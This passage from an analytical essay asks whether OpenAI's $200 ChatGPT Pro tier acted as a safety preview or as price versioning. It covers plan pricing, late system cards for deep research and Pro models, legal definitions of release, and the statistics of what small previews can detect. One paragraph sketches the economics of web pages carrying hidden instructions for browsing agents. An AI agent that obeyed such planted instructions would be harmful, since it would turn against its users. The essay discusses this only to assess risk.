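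Among individual subscribers, though, Pro could bring in as much revenue as Plus. The same forecast predicted that Plus would lose 80% of its subscribers, mostly to an $8 plan with advertising, and end the year with about 9 million. Just 900,000 people paying $200 would match the revenue from 9 million paying $20. OpenAI also had reason to care about every source of income. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, cited a Financial Times report that the company had spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion.

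### Prices and allowances since the launch

OpenAI kept Pro at a single price for 16 months and then changed the plan repeatedly. The later changes mostly concern the Codex and ChatGPT Work agents.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI launches Pro at $200 a month |
| 9 April 2026 | OpenAI adds a $100 plan with five times the Codex usage of Plus |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses new subscriptions and upgrades to the $200 plan |
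| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI launches a $500 plan and announces that it will halve Work and Codex usage on the $200 plan from 30 October |
| 29 October 2026 | OpenAI cancels the cut and doubles Work and Codex usage on the $100 and $500 plans |

Thurrott reported that the $100 and $200 plans had the same core capabilities when the $100 plan launched, so customers were choosing mainly between amounts of use. OpenAI described Plus as suitable for "lighter use" and the $100 plan as "built for real projects". This is versioning by quantity, which is hard to separate here from charging for computing power, because people who use more also cost more to serve.

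The $100 plan offered five times the usage of Plus for five times the price. The $200 plan offered 20 times the usage for ten times the price, so each dollar bought twice as much. This bulk discount for the heaviest users is weak evidence that saving chips was not the company's main concern. If the April ratio still held in the autumn, the planned cut would have made a dollar buy the same amount of usage on all three plans.

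*‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the cut on the day OpenAI announced it, along with the $500 plan. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, new $200 subscribers would get the lower allowance immediately, while existing ones could keep the old allowance through 29 October. OpenAI justified the cut by saying its models had become more efficient. Customers objected, and the company reversed its decision on the day the old allowance was due to expire. "We heard your kind feedback," Sottiaux wrote in a post (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

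Sottiaux described the change as a doubling for every Pro plan, but according to the updated version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, the only subscribers on the $200 plan who got twice as much were those with the lower allowance, which brought them up to the old level. Usage on Plus didn't change. OpenAI was now offering more computing power to most of its Pro customers, seven weeks after it stopped selling the $200 plan for lack of capacity. Extra capacity or cheaper models may have made that possible, but OpenAI said it dropped the cut because customers disliked it.

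The strongest evidence of versioning in the current plans is a speed setting called Ultrafast. Among the Pro tiers, only the $500 plan includes it for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It uses up the plan's allowance at eight times the standard rate, and after that the subscriber pays for credits at six times the standard rate. People on the $100 and $200 plans can't use it with those two models, however many credits they buy. OpenAI already has a price for each use, so if cost were the only concern, it could sell Ultrafast to anyone who bought the credits. Fast hardware may be in short supply, but restricting Ultrafast to the $500 plan also gives people a reason to buy that plan.

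OpenAI has also moved towards charging for computation more directly. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reported that ChatGPT, Work and Codex would draw on a single allowance from December 2026, with an exemption for quick chat replies. OpenAI would measure usage in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so harder tasks and more advanced models would use up more of the allowance. This rations computing power better than a monthly fee with unlimited use. It also weakens the case for keeping a costly product off Plus altogether, since Plus subscribers could use it sparingly and would reach their limit sooner.

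### Whether OpenAI gave up revenue on Operator

Xataka On, by contrast, argued that OpenAI had put refining Operator ahead of quick revenue at launch, because it deliberately kept the number of users down with a $200 plan. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company had no financial agreements with Operator's partners, which included Instacart and Uber. Pro subscriptions were therefore its only income from the agent.

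Without commissions to lose, OpenAI seems to have sacrificed less revenue by limiting Operator to Pro. Existing Plus subscribers would have paid the same $20 a month with or without Operator, so a launch on Plus would have earned more only by attracting new subscribers or keeping old ones from leaving. A Plus subscriber who upgraded to Pro for Operator paid another $180 a month, as much as nine new Plus subscribers. Leaving aside cancellations and the cost of computing power, OpenAI gave up revenue only if a Plus launch would have attracted more than nine new subscribers for each upgrade it lost. A popular agent could have attracted that many, but Xataka On gave no figures suggesting that Operator would have.

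OpenAI at first offered Operator only in the United States, which is a better sign of restraint. Excluding Pro subscribers elsewhere, who paid the same $200, did nothing to sell the plan. Legal obstacles abroad could also explain the exclusion, so it is only modest evidence of caution.

A commercial motive wouldn't make the safety reason false. Limiting Operator to Pro could save computing power and sell subscriptions while also reducing the number of people exposed to its early errors. But these aims conflict, because OpenAI would want to keep the first group small for safety until the product met its condition for wider release, yet would earn more from every added Pro subscriber as long as the fee covered the cost of serving them. OpenAI eventually closed the $200 plan to new subscribers in September 2026 because it was short of computing capacity.

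## The argument that a $200 release is a full release

A third position holds that OpenAI has released a product once it goes on sale to Pro subscribers, because anyone with $200 can buy Pro, and that OpenAI therefore owes the public a safety report on the same day. On this view, OpenAI may start with a small audience, whether for safety or for money, but it may not use the audience's size as a reason to keep its test results private.

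This also affects the safety argument. If early subscribers are supposed to find failures that testers missed, knowing what the testers found will help them. Outside researchers can also point out risks that a company forgot to test for, but only if they can read about the tests it ran.

### The dispute over deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 with capability scores and a list of known weaknesses, but no system card. Two days earlier it had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Deep research ran on an early version of the full o3, which OpenAI had not yet released in any other form.

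Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was eager to try the product but disappointed that OpenAI had not published a system card or even a brief discussion of red teaming. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam had just doubled, and he thought some of o3-mini's capabilities were already becoming potentially dangerous. He also found the launch post vague. OpenAI had promised "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks, but Brundage couldn't tell whether red teaming had started, or whether OpenAI would stop the deployment if it led to a High rating. He wrote that he agreed with iterative deployment, "but that doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

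Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quoted Brundage in *We're in Deep Research* and asked OpenAI for an explanation. OpenAI sent him a formal statement, which it also added to its launch page on 3 February. The company said it had carried out safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and internal governance reviews on the model, and had rated it Medium risk. It said it had also tested the risks of web browsing and added safeguards, and that it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

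Mowshowitz also reported that OpenAI tested models under the Preparedness Framework before even a limited release, but believed it had to publish safety information only when a new model reached Plus subscribers, free users or developers using its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model). A release to Pro subscribers alone didn't count. Mowshowitz is the only source for this as a general rule, though OpenAI's public statement is consistent with it.

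He thought OpenAI had made the wrong distinction, and saw a better case for distinguishing the API from the chatbot. Anyone could pay for Pro, and someone who needed more than 100 queries could open a second account, so for the most serious risks the release was not very limited. He suspected that OpenAI had hurried because of R1, a rival model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed this. He had some sympathy for the view that a product this slow, with so few queries, was mostly harmless. He was more worried about how OpenAI would act in future, when the stakes were higher and the competition stronger.

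On 5 February, OpenAI extended deep research to Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, still without publishing a system card. It published the card on 25 February, when Plus subscribers got access. Plus subscribers could run 10 queries a month, while the limit for Pro subscribers rose to 120. OpenAI's rule for when to publish its safety report therefore depended on how many people had access, not on how much each of them could use the product.

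### What OpenAI had promised

Mowshowitz called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of two sets of voluntary commitments OpenAI had accepted, one arranged by the White House and the other made at an international summit in Seoul.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the more specific promise. Companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. OpenAI's launch post for deep research covered only the limitations. The statement of 3 February added that safety evaluations had taken place and gave the overall rating, but it did not include detailed results.

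It is less clear that the promise applied. The commitments cover only models that are "overall more powerful" than any already released. Deep research scored about twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam as the 13.0% that o3-mini got at its highest setting, but deep research could use a browser and programming tools. OpenAI could have argued that an agent specialised for research was not more powerful overall. The commitments also don't define a "public release" or set a deadline for the report, so a company could publish it 23 days after release without clearly breaking the promise.

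Two other passages support the critics. The introduction describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes publishing the results of safety assessments. The commitments also state that companies should publish the reports so that users understand the known capabilities and limitations of the systems they use, and Pro subscribers were using deep research from the first day.

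The Seoul commitments add little. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), OpenAI and 15 other companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of a "model or system". The word "system" makes it harder to exclude an agent like deep research. But the text doesn't specify when a company must report, and it lacks the phrase about "public releases" that Mowshowitz quoted when he cited both sets of commitments. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit, but OpenAI's statement relied on neither exception.

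Mowshowitz's complaint about the spirit of the commitments is therefore well founded, at least for the White House text, but it would be much harder to prove that OpenAI violated their exact wording.

### What OpenAI had done and what outsiders could not check

In OpenAI's defence, it delayed only the publication of its tests. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had completed safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before Pro subscribers got access. It had trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages and had strengthened protections for personal information. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the Preparedness results and set the risk ratings. A medium rating was low enough for release under OpenAI's rules, so nothing in the card suggests that the company broke them by selling the product early.

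OpenAI also had a practical reason to wait. It was still testing deep research during those weeks, and a card published on 2 February would have left that work out. But it could have published an early version and updated it. It had also published a card for Operator, another Pro-only product, on the day Operator launched.

For most of those 23 days, outsiders had little more than a single overall rating. They didn't know that OpenAI had rated the model Medium in all four of its risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It was the first OpenAI model rated Medium in cybersecurity. They also didn't know how close the model was to High for biological threats, or how well the new protections against prompt injection worked.

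Outside researchers couldn't check OpenAI's reasoning either. The Medium rating for persuasion, for example, depended partly on low usage limits that OpenAI already planned to raise. An expert might have questioned that rating in early February, but nobody outside OpenAI knew what it was based on. Researchers also couldn't judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, which matters because OpenAI regarded its results as a lower bound.

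In the card, OpenAI only partly answered Brundage's question about red teaming. It described its external red teamers' work but gave no dates, so readers can't tell how much of that work came before the Pro release.

The missing information also mattered for other models. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should have used deep research when it tested o3-mini, and should use it in all future Preparedness testing. A Pro subscriber can pass the output of one product to another, and a safety test of either product alone wouldn't measure what the two can do together. Mowshowitz quoted one early user, Paul Calcraft, who had failed to solve a computer graphics problem, as had several models, including o1 pro mode. Calcraft more or less solved it by having deep research gather information and then giving the result to o1 pro mode.

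### Safety reports for other Pro models

OpenAI eventually gave deep research its own system card, but it has usually covered the Pro versions of its reasoning models in the card for the ordinary version or referred readers to that card.

| Product | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| o1 pro mode | 5 December 2024 | No card of its own; OpenAI published one for o1 |
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | Own card on the first day |
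| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | Own card after 23 days |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | OpenAI referred readers to the o3 card |
| GPT-5 Pro | August 2025 | GPT-5 card, mostly using results from the ordinary reasoning model |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | No card of its own |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | No card of its own; OpenAI published one for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 card, with separate tests in certain cases |
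| Dots | 29 September 2026 | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on the first day |

The o1 system card was a poor guide to o1 pro mode. Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), found no sign that OpenAI had tested the Pro version. Some results didn't describe the released version of ordinary o1 either. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon confirmed that the company had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved during development, and that the released o1 was better. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released models and had received no substantive reply two days later. He assumed OpenAI had repeated the tests on the final versions but couldn't confirm it.

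o3-pro had no card of its own because it shared o3's underlying model. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company had found that o3 did not reach High in any of the three risk categories it then tracked. Price can't explain the missing card in this case. As InfoQ (2025) reported, OpenAI also sold o3-pro through the API, which was enough to require disclosure under the rule that Mowshowitz had described.

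Brundage objected that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He thought OpenAI should say so if it had skipped a full assessment because the results were unlikely to differ much. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own results on the charts.

The disagreement is about how much extra computation can change a model's risk. OpenAI has described its later Pro versions as the same model with "parallel test time compute", which means that the model works on a question several times at once. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent attempts, and that the system always recognises a correct answer when it has one. The chance of returning a correct answer is then

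$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is about 83%. Real systems will do worse, because their attempts are not fully independent and they sometimes pick the wrong answer. Still, a model that is safely below a danger threshold on one attempt could be above it in a Pro version.

The usual reply is that anyone with the ordinary model can ask it the same question many times. If the ordinary model is safe even when someone does this, the Pro version adds little risk. This argument works best for tasks where the user can recognise a good answer. A novice who wanted to make a biological weapon might be unable to tell which of eight sets of instructions was correct, and a Pro version would choose for them.

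OpenAI has partly accepted this concern. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) treats safety results for the ordinary reasoning model as "strong proxies" for the Pro version, and OpenAI did not repeat those tests on it. But the company ran its biological tests on the Pro version, because the ordinary model was close to the High threshold and extra computation could raise its scores.

Outside researchers found no such explanation for two later models, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a colleague (2026) reported that they had found no public safety tests of either model. They noticed the gap after accidentally spending $6,000 to run biology research tasks on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. The Pro version did considerably better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, it performed about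 as well without tools as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, did with them.

Mahajan and the colleague later corrected their post, because other people had already raised the problem with o3-pro and GPT-5, and because the Pro versions were probably the ordinary models with more computation. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's other safeguards applied to it. Their evidence supports the narrower complaint that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had considered separate tests for these two models, even though OpenAI had shown with GPT-5 that a Pro version sometimes needs them.

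OpenAI was clearer about GPT-5.5 Pro. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again used the ordinary model's results as proxies for Pro's, but OpenAI tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computation could materially affect a risk or the safeguards needed. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz considered this approach fine in most cases.

By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing safety information even for releases smaller than a Pro launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that selected organisations would get access first, and that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and API developers would follow in the coming days. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the first day, 3 September, before anyone could use the model through a subscription. It then corrected and extended the card over the next four weeks, as it could have done with a card for deep research.

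The launch of dots on 29 September is a closer comparison with deep research, since dots were also agents that Pro subscribers received well before Plus subscribers. OpenAI added an appendix about dots to the Astra card that same day, doing what Brundage and Mowshowitz had asked for in February 2025. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI had come to agree with them, because by then California law required some disclosure at release.

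### Legal definitions of release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as that report if it contains the required information.

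California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition makes no exception for a high price or a small number of customers. A Pro subscriber is a third party who uses the model, so a Pro-only release counts as deployment.

There is an exception for giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. It would cover hired red teamers and perhaps a few organisations that a developer had asked to test a model. OpenAI would struggle to apply it to a research preview on Pro, because subscribers pay $200 a month to use the product for their own work, even if the company also learns from them.

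SB 53 became law after deep research launched, and it might not have covered the product anyway. The law applies only to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and OpenAI has not published how many it used to train o3. If o3 was above that threshold, OpenAI would have to publish a report on the first day of a similar launch today. The report could be much shorter than a full system card, although large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

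Under *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, a company makes an AI system or general-purpose model available on the market by supplying it commercially for others to use or distribute, whether or not they pay. "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. Under these definitions, OpenAI placed deep research on the EU market on 5 February 2025, when it opened the product to Pro subscribers there, 20 days before it published its system card.

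That did not make the missing card illegal, because the Act's obligations for general-purpose models started to apply only in August 2025. They require developers to give most of their documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the models, so the public would not necessarily see a full safety report. European law supports the critics' claim that a paid preview is a release, but it doesn't fully support their claim that the public should get the report at once.

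Neither law would exempt a release because it cost $200. It is less clear whether a Pro version needs its own report, because California's requirement applies to new or substantially modified models. GPT-5.4 Pro came out two months after California's law took effect. If it was the same model as GPT-5.4 Thinking, run with more computation, OpenAI could argue that one report covered both, even if the Pro version performed much better on a dangerous task.

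## Who the Pro subscribers are and which failures they can reveal

Even if a Pro launch counts as a full release, Pro subscribers could still be a good group to encounter a product's failures first. They are certainly few, but the case for starting with them is much stronger if they are also more expert than other users and notice errors that others would miss. There is little public evidence that they are more expert.

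### The number of subscribers

OpenAI has not published a count of Pro subscribers. The available figures are estimates and forecasts, or they include people on other plans.

| Date | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Pro | At least 125,000, estimated from revenue |
| July 2025 | Plus and Pro together | About 35 million |
| February 2026 | All paid individual plans | More than 50 million |
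| 2026 (forecast) | Pro | Less than 1% of 122 million |
| December 2026 | Paid individual and business plans | More than 100 million |

*OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reported the July 2025 figure and put it at roughly 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If Pro still had the 0.7% share of paying customers that Earnest Analytics measured that January, it had about 245,000 subscribers in July. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported the totals for February and December 2026.

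ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). With 125,000 subscribers, Pro would have reached about one user in 2,400. By December 2026 there were 1.2 billion weekly users, and the forecast implies that at most one in 1,000 had Pro. That share may be too low, because The Information reported that OpenAI made the forecast at the start of the year, before it introduced the $100 plan in April.

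That spring, Pro subscribers also came to include people on the $100 plan, who paid half as much as earlier subscribers. They probably wanted it mainly for programming, since The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) describes extra use of Codex as the plan's main attraction.

### Expertise, skill with AI and willingness to pay

An expert in a subject can tell when a report on it is wrong. Someone skilled with AI knows which errors these systems tend to make and how to provoke them. Someone willing to pay $200 a month has a good income, an employer who pays, or a problem worth the money. A person can have subject expertise, skill with AI, or willingness to pay without having the other two, and OpenAI requires only payment for a Pro subscription.

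OpenAI said at launch that Pro was for researchers and engineers, among others, but these were the customers it hoped for. Altman, quoted in Entrepreneur, described the buyers as ChatGPT "power users" who wanted "more compute than $20 a month can buy". Heavy use is some evidence of skill with AI but very little evidence of expertise in medicine or law.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of ChatGPT's users, found that work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professional occupations. The researchers drew a random sample of messages from the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025, and had a language model classify them so that no person needed to read them. They also matched some users to broad categories of job and education. Because the main results combine the three plans, Pro subscribers barely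 affect them, and the study doesn't settle who those subscribers are.

OpenAI could probably say more about what Pro subscribers do. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports on a study of 1.5 million conversations. If one in 2,400 users had Pro, and these subscribers used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, a random sample of that size would contain about 600 of their conversations, and more if they were heavier users. That would be enough for a rough profile of their use.

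The closest thing to a profile of Pro subscribers is a chart in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which tracks how likely messages on each plan are to be about work, starting in September 2024. But a person can use ChatGPT at work without being able to judge its answers. The data also exclude Codex, and OpenAI doesn't break down its figures on age and first names by plan. People who have opted out of having their data used for training are left out too (OpenAI, 2026). Lawyers and doctors with confidential material have good reason to opt out, so the data may miss some of the experts who could judge ChatGPT's answers.

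Public data therefore don't show what Pro subscribers do for a living, what qualifications they have or how old they are. Studies of similar groups offer some clues:

- Earnest Analytics found that ChatGPT's paying customers were more likely to subscribe to services such as GitHub and Twilio, which programmers use. This suggests some technical skill, but more than 99% of those customers had Plus.
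- *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites research showing that people used Comet, a browser agent from the company Perplexity, mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. Operator was a similar product, so its first users may have been similar too.
- *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used agent configurations on GitHub to compare how much different occupations had adopted AI agents. Adoption rose with wages, but at a given wage it was lower in occupations that require a master's degree or more than in those that require a bachelor's.

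The GitHub result is a reason not to treat income as a sign of expertise. In the study's regression, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of wages was associated with a 0.036 increase in the adoption index, while an advanced degree requirement was associated with a 0.031 decrease. An occupation with that requirement would therefore need wages about 2.4 times those of an otherwise similar occupation without it to have the same predicted adoption. However, programmers who share their code on GitHub are an unusual group, and the study didn't cover subscriptions.

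Skill with chatbots also may not carry over to agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes a study in which 31 people thought aloud while attempting two tasks each with Operator or a rival agent, Manus. Most of them used chatbots often, but all were new to agents. Nearly everyone who used Operator on its first day was also new to agents.

### What specialists noticed in deep research

Specialists can catch errors in deep research's reports that other subscribers would miss. *We're in Deep Research* includes an early review by a user named Ted, who tried the agent on a complex subfield he knew well. He judged about 90% of the result to be a coherent summary of earlier work and 10% to be total nonsense, which a non-expert couldn't have told apart from the rest. This was one person's impression, so the 10% isn't an error rate for the product. But if it was typical, almost every subscriber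 received nonsense in their first few reports, and only some could have recognized it.

Another reviewer, Simeon, praised deep research for quick surveys of literature that the user barely knows. A third, Siebe, warned against judging it that way, since someone who doesn't know a field can't tell whether a summary of it is good. Abu El Banat compared its answers about his own profession to the work of an above-average graduate student on a summer project, which covered the basics but lacked some specialist knowledge. On subjects where he was an amateur, he found it extremely helpful. The agent may have done better on those questions, which included weighing up options for him personally, but he was also less able to see its mistakes there.

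Catching some errors took specific knowledge rather than professional training. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, asked for comments on a draft paper, and the agent repeatedly attributed claims to him that he hadn't made. Steve Sokolowski, who was involved in a lawsuit, asked deep research to argue the other side's case for dismissing it. The agent relied on poor websites that oversimplified the law, and it seemed to forget key parts of the complaint. Sokolowski noticed because he knew the complaint and compared the websites with the text of the laws. Colin Fraser asked about basketball teams, and the answer included players who had left them, an error any keen fan could catch.

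The specialist most enthusiastic about deep research was Derya Unutmaz, a medical researcher who works on cancer immunotherapy. He used it on two cancer cases, one in his area and one slightly outside it, and called both reports "simply impeccable". OpenAI had given him a free Pro subscription in December 2024, and he had been using deep research since the Friday before the launch. If OpenAI wanted experts to test a product, it could choose them directly, as it had chosen him.

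Experts also spend much of their time outside their field. The philosopher Seth Lazar used deep research to shop for a camera and noticed it gave too much weight to old websites. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said many people at the company were using it to find products to buy. One heavy user, who posts as xjdr, wrote that it could completely replace him for research on subjects he knew nothing about, and expected to use all 100 of his monthly queries that day. Mowshowitz wondered how xjdr could find time to read the reports. A subscriber like this gives OpenAI a lot of data but checks little of what the tool produces.

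These reactions show that some of the first users could catch errors that most readers would miss. Mowshowitz picked the reactions from public posts about deep research, so they don't show how common such users were among Pro subscribers.

### What a trial of a given size can show

If a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in $n$ tasks is

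$$1-(1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every task goes well. The table gives this chance for trials of three sizes.

| Failure rate | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A small trial is enough to reveal common problems. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* had 31 participants, which gives a 96% chance that at least one of them would encounter a problem that affects one person in ten. The chance falls to 27% for a problem that affects one person in a hundred.

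The same formula gives a limit on how common a failure could be if a trial never found it. Suppose that $n$ tasks all go well. To find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean result, set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms:

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. OpenAI tested Operator on 100 tasks before launch, so any type of error that didn't appear could still have affected up to about 3% of such tasks.

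A system that has not failed in early access can still fail many times a day after a wider release. After 100,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If users then run 10 million tasks a day, that rate would produce 300 failures a day.

The real limit is often higher, because the tasks in a preview aren't independent. One person may give an agent the same type of task every day, on the same few websites. If each person contributes $m$ tasks, and $\rho$ measures how closely the outcomes of one person's tasks go together (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the trial is worth roughly

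$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. If 1,000 people run 100 tasks each and $\rho$ is 0.1, then 100,000 tasks are worth only about 9,200. The upper bound rises to about 1 in 3,000, or more than 3,000 failures a day at the larger scale. Pro subscribers use ChatGPT heavily, so a given number of tasks comes from fewer people than it would on a cheaper plan.

Even so, the deep research preview probably had enough users for quite rare failures to occur. If 125,000 subscribers had each run one report in the 23 days before the Plus release, an error that affected one report in 10,000 would almost certainly have occurred. A larger group would have helped little with errors like that. It was harder to ensure that someone recognised the error and told OpenAI, and that the group included the right kinds of users.

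### Why the kind of user matters

Both formulas apply only to the people who took part in the trial. The product can fail much more often for a wider audience that uses it differently.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations with people in acute distress, and in no others. Such people account for 1 in 10,000 conversations on Pro and 1 in 500 on the free plan. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. On Pro, the failure would affect 1 conversation in 10 million, so a trial of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of revealing it. On the free plan, it would affect 1 in 500,000, and the same trial would have about an 86% chance. OpenAI would need 20 million Pro conversations to match that.

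A Pro trial with no failures in a million conversations would also be misleading. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 failures per million, which might seem low enough to go ahead. But only about 100 of those conversations would be with people in distress, so the trial would show only that the failure rate in that group is probably below 3%. A million conversations on the free plan would include 2,000 such people, so the upper bound there would be 60 dangerous replies, 20 times the bound the Pro trial seems to give.

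An audience can change this much in a short time, as ChatGPT's did. Early users were disproportionately male, according to Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI reported that, among users whose names it could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Messages unrelated to work also rose from 53% of the total to more than 70% in about a year. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reported that the work-related share kept falling until the end of 2025.

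These figures compare early and late users of the whole service, not Pro and free users. But they suggest that subscribers to a plan aimed at researchers and engineers became less like the general audience over that period. By mid-2025, 11% of consumer use was what OpenAI calls "expressing", mostly personal reflection, exploration and play. A chatbot can do harm in such conversations without making a factual error, and a specialist checking citations wouldn't notice the harm.

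### Failures that a small paying group tends to miss

A rough calculation shows why attackers might ignore an agent that few people use. Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 on a web page with hidden instructions for a browsing agent, 1% of the agents that visit the page follow them, and each success brings in $50. The page earns an average of 50 cents per visit, so it needs 10,000 visits to break even. If one user in 1,000 sends an agent there, a preview with 125,000 users produces 125 visits and about $60, while an audience of 20 million produces 20,000 visits and $10,000.

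No calculation from the preview's clean record can correct for this, because the failure rate itself rises with the number of users. But Pro subscribers may have more money or more valuable work accounts than other people, which would make them better targets for attacks on individuals. Security researchers also attack new products to build their reputations, which gives them a reason to report what they find.

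A Pro preview would also probably miss harms to children, since few children can pay $200 a month, though some may use a parent's account. There is little published research on children's use of any plan, because OpenAI excludes users with a declared age under 18 from its usage data. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* noted that the 2025 study also left out minors, along with deleted and banned accounts. OpenAI can monitor children's conversations for safety, but outsiders can't use its published research to estimate how much a Pro preview would miss.

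Young adults may be underrepresented as well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that people under 35 sent the largest share of messages on individual plans. But Pro's high price seems likely to favour older people with established incomes, although no public figures on Pro subscribers confirm this.

Some effects take longer to appear than a preview lasts. GPT-4.5 was exclusive to Pro for six days and deep research for 23. If people gradually stop checking an agent's work after a month of good results, neither preview was long enough to reveal it, even with a million subscribers. Operator's preview was better suited to finding slow effects because it lasted almost six months. A false claim in a research report may also cause harm only when someone acts on it, and by then the user may no longer connect the harm to the report.

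The product can also affect people who don't use it, in ways that become noticeable only when many others do. The economist Kevin Bryan had deep research draft a paper on an American tariff of 1890, and thought it was better than some human-written papers he had refereed. In *We're in Deep Research* he predicted that academia would get an "insane" amount of low-quality AI writing, because people could get papers they had "written" in a day into lesser journals. Journals could easily handle a few hundred such papers, but hundreds of thousands would burden referees, even though each author might still report being very satisfied with the agent.

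Dots could have similar effects. When OpenAI extended them to Plus, it suggested that a dot could notice a price cut on a television its owner had just bought, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request. Shops can afford generous refund policies partly because few customers claim. If millions of agents claimed on every purchase, shops might tighten their rules for everyone, including people without a dot. A preview among Pro subscribers would show that the feature works and saves money, but it would not reveal this effect.

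### What a limited stage can still achieve

A defender of the Pro stage can reply that experts make up for some of these gaps by reporting subtle errors that a larger and more typical group would miss. The detection formula supports this if it includes the chance that someone notices. Let $r$ be the probability that a user who meets a failure recognises it and reports it. The chance that the company receives at least one report is then

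$$1-(1-pr)^n$$

Suppose a subtle error affects 1 research report in 1,000, only a specialist would recognise it, and one specialist in ten would tell the company. In a general audience where specialists read 1% of the reports, $r$ is 0.001, and 10,000 reports would have about a 1% chance of alerting the company. If specialists read half the reports, $r$ is 0.05 and the chance rises to 39%. The general audience would need 500,000 reports to reach the same chance. These numbers are also invented, but a difference of this size would be a strong reason to start with experts.

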